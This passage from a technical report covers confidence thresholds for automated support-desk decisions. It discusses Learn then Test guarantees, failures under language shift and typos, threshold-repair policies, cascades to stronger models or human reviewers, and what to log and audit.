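| Laya as released | 82 | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya after fine-tuning | 90 | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

Part of Learn then Test's record comes from samples in which no threshold passes. These count as meeting the error guarantee, so the error rates have to be read alongside the number of cases decided.

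The Bayesian rule also uses a lower bound, but it checks every threshold and keeps the lowest one that passes, even if a higher one failed. It met its target in 183 of the evaluations and clearly missed it in one, and the result was inconclusive in six. On average it decided more cases than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. But it has no guarantee, and the risk is greatest when the search skips a failed threshold and settles on one that accepts many more cases. A developer can detect this by running both searches on the same labels and comparing the results.

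Brom and Weigang then checked six cases on about 3,000 new items in each of two languages. The guarantees of both rules with a lower bound still held in four cases but failed in the other two. In one of these, a fine-tuned Laya model was right on 97.5% of the original items but only 96.5% of the new ones, and Learn then Test's thresholds for a guarantee of 99% failed in 30% of the samples. In the other, accuracy barely changed, but the confidence ranked the new items differently, and a guarantee of 95% failed in 6.1% of the samples. The new items came from the same dataset, so even a small difference between the labelled cases and later ones can break the guarantee.

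Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied software that cannot send doubtful cases to a person and instead takes the cautious action, such as blocking a message that might be harmful. The guarantee is a limit on the share of harmful messages among those the software allows. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%. Treating the scores as calibrated exceeded the limit in 42.0% of the cases they could evaluate, compared with 51.7% for choosing by sample accuracy and 7.8% for Learn then Test.

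The 7.8% is consistent with Brom and Weigang's perfect record because Messoudi and Mansar accepted a 10% risk of a bad threshold and judged each threshold on a single test set, where chance alone can push the result over the limit. Learn then Test also found no usable threshold in 129 of their 282 cases.

Their results for Jev show that a threshold taken directly from the scores can be too strict or too lenient. With a limit of 15% on one moderation dataset, this threshold allowed only 68.7% of the harmless messages, while Learn then Test allowed 96.8% and stayed within the limit. On another dataset, 20.8% of the messages the threshold allowed were harmful, and Learn then Test reduced this to 11.7%.

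Small samples and weak confidence signals make it harder to find a threshold. With 200 labelled questions for each combination of model and question set, Shen could certify a threshold for 3 of 22 combinations when allowing up to 20% of accepted answers to be wrong, and for none when allowing 10%. Fine-tuning on the task can help. For Kev, the open decision model, Messoudi and Mansar found a threshold at the 15% limit on one of six datasets before fine-tuning and on all six afterwards. The fine-tuning took about 10,000 labelled examples and 37 minutes on one graphics card.

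### New languages and typing errors

Brom and Weigang set a confidence threshold for Jev in English so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be correct. The same threshold met this target in 8 of 51 other locales. In English, Jev was right on 96.2% of the requests above the threshold, 1.2 percentage points more than the target. Over 99% of the requests were above it, so almost any loss of accuracy in another language also reduced the accuracy of the accepted answers. The threshold met the target in every locale where Jev's accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and missed it in every locale where accuracy fell by 1.2 or more.

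Checking calibration would not have revealed the problem. Jev's expected calibration error was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale. The threshold was too low for the new languages even though the confidence values remained fairly accurate on average.

The obvious fix is to label cases in each language. For the fine-tuned Laya model, a threshold set in English held in 6 locales. When Learn then Test set a separate threshold for each locale, using 1,000 labelled requests from that locale, the thresholds held in 20. For Laya as released, the same change raised the number of locales where the threshold held from 1 to 35, but the software then decided only 45 of every 1,000 requests in the median locale.

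Messy typing can make a confidence threshold fail even when the language stays the same. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean text, then added typos to 10% of the words, swapped some neighbouring words and removed accents, capitals and punctuation. Jev's accuracy in English fell from 96.1% to 94.8%, and 75% of the thresholds that had met a 95% guarantee on clean text no longer did. The fine-tuned Laya model lost more accuracy, and nearly all its thresholds failed.

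A single typo can change a model's decision even when its confidence is high. Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and these typos changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned model's decisions. In English, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993, but chose to play music when "temperature" was misspelled as "temprature".

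Training on noisy text recovers some of the lost accuracy. Adding random errors to half of the training examples, which required no extra labels, raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6% and did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean text. The desk should still set its threshold using tickets as customers write them, because correcting the spelling in the labelled sample would make the threshold look safer than it is.

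Changing the subject of the questions can raise the error rate more than adding typos does. Shen applied confidence thresholds set on school science questions to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The error rate exceeded the 20% limit for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Repairing a threshold as conditions change

Brom and Weigang compared nine ways of responding to change, using streams of 9,000 requests in which something changed partway through. In one stream new topics appeared, and in another the correct labels for two pairs of request types were swapped. The promise was 95% accuracy among the accepted answers. A mistake cost 10, each review or audit cost 1, and retraining was free. The table shows the results for six policies, with each period covering 500 requests:

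| Policy | New topics: periods below 95% | New topics: cost per request | Swapped labels: periods below 95% | Swapped labels: cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 0.920 | 96% | 0.883 |
| Retrain after every 3,000 requests | 83% | 0.720 | 62% | 0.806 |
| Retrain when an audit shows a problem | 86% | 0.764 | 93% | 0.825 |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level | 57% | 0.742 | 38% | 0.781 |
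| The same, giving old labels less weight | 26% | 0.728 | 22% | 0.762 |
| Reset the threshold every period with Learn then Test | 37% | 0.668 | 21% | 0.773 |

Resetting the threshold worked better than retraining and had the lowest cost when new topics appeared. But it needed far more human work, with 302 labels per 1,000 requests for the new topics and 572 for the swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for retraining in response to audits. Brom and Weigang had set out to test this retraining policy, and it failed the criterion they had registered in advance.

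Resetting can also be unnecessary. When the stream switched from Portuguese to English, which barely affected this model, the guarantee held in every period under both the reset and the audit policy. Resetting used 94 more labels per 1,000 requests and prevented 8 more mistakes, so it was worthwhile only if preventing one mistake was worth more than about 12 reviews.

None of the policies reliably restored the promised 95%. After new topics appeared, even the best policy left about a quarter of the periods below that level. When a change is this large, someone at the desk should decide whether the model is still fit for the job, because moving the threshold doesn't train the model on the new topics.

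### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person

A desk can also send its low-confidence tickets to a stronger, more expensive model, an arrangement called a cascade. In one judging study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the stronger model scored 93.1 on its own, and a cascade scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost.

A cascade is more accurate than the stronger model alone if the first model makes fewer errors on the tickets it keeps than the stronger model would have made on them. Suppose the first model keeps 600 tickets and gets 18 wrong. If the stronger model would have made 60 errors on those tickets, keeping them avoids 42 errors. If it would have made the same 18 errors, keeping them saves money but doesn't improve accuracy.

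In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three inexpensive language models usually shared Jev's confident errors. Jev and the language models each made the same 5,003 judgments about texts. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent.

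As a result, no cascade that started with Jev and used these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers picked the threshold with hindsight. Using stronger, more expensive models as the second stage didn't solve the problem. But on seven of the nine sets of texts, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

Some of the shared errors may be disputes about the labels. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. Still, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that Jev was right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other language models all judged correctly, so it rarely made a mistake that none of the others made.

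Before paying for a second model, a support desk can test it on labelled tickets that the first model got wrong, because the second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of those errors it would correct. The desk should look separately at the confident errors, since a cascade never sends those to the second model.

A person is more likely to notice what both models miss, but has limited time. In a study of crash reports that Tang and Zheng describe, people had to review only 0.8% of the flagged records to reach 90% precision across all variables combined, but up to 72% for individual variables. A desk should therefore work out the review load for each kind of ticket before promising an accuracy for it.

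### What to log and when to withdraw a threshold

For every ticket, the desk should log the text, the question and the typed confidence. Shen recommends recording the raw confidence, the recalibrated confidence, the threshold and the action. In one of Shen's examples, a model answered a legal question incorrectly with a confidence of 0.90. Recalibration lowered this to 0.696, below the threshold of 0.702, so the question went to a person. Logging all four values lets anyone see why the software did not act.

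The log also needs outcomes from a random audit of the tickets that the software forwarded. The desk can't judge the software's accuracy on these from the tickets that went to a person, because the software chose those for being doubtful. The audit has to be random because no one can tell confident errors from confident right answers without checking them.

The desk should withdraw a threshold as soon as the model version, the prompt or the list of options changes, without waiting for errors to appear. Brom and Weigang found that Jev 1.13 and 1.14 chose differently on 1.4% of Portuguese requests. If all of those different choices were worse, they would use up a slack of 1.2 points.

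Gradual changes are harder to catch. Brom and Weigang's audit covered 5% of accepted requests, about 25 per period. If accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%, a sample of 25 will contain at most one error 27% of the time. The policy that retrained only when the audit gave strong evidence of a problem typically reacted 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 requests after the labels were swapped.

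The desk can keep a threshold only while recent audits support the promise, rather than until they contradict it. This catches problems sooner but requires many more labels. A system that is right 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting 59 audited tickets in a row right, so with an audit of that size the desk would usually withdraw a good threshold. With several hundred audited tickets per period, this stricter policy makes sense for refunds, where a mistake is expensive. For forwarding tickets, the desk might accept catching problems later. Once it withdraws a threshold, it should send every ticket to a person until a new labelled sample supports a replacement.
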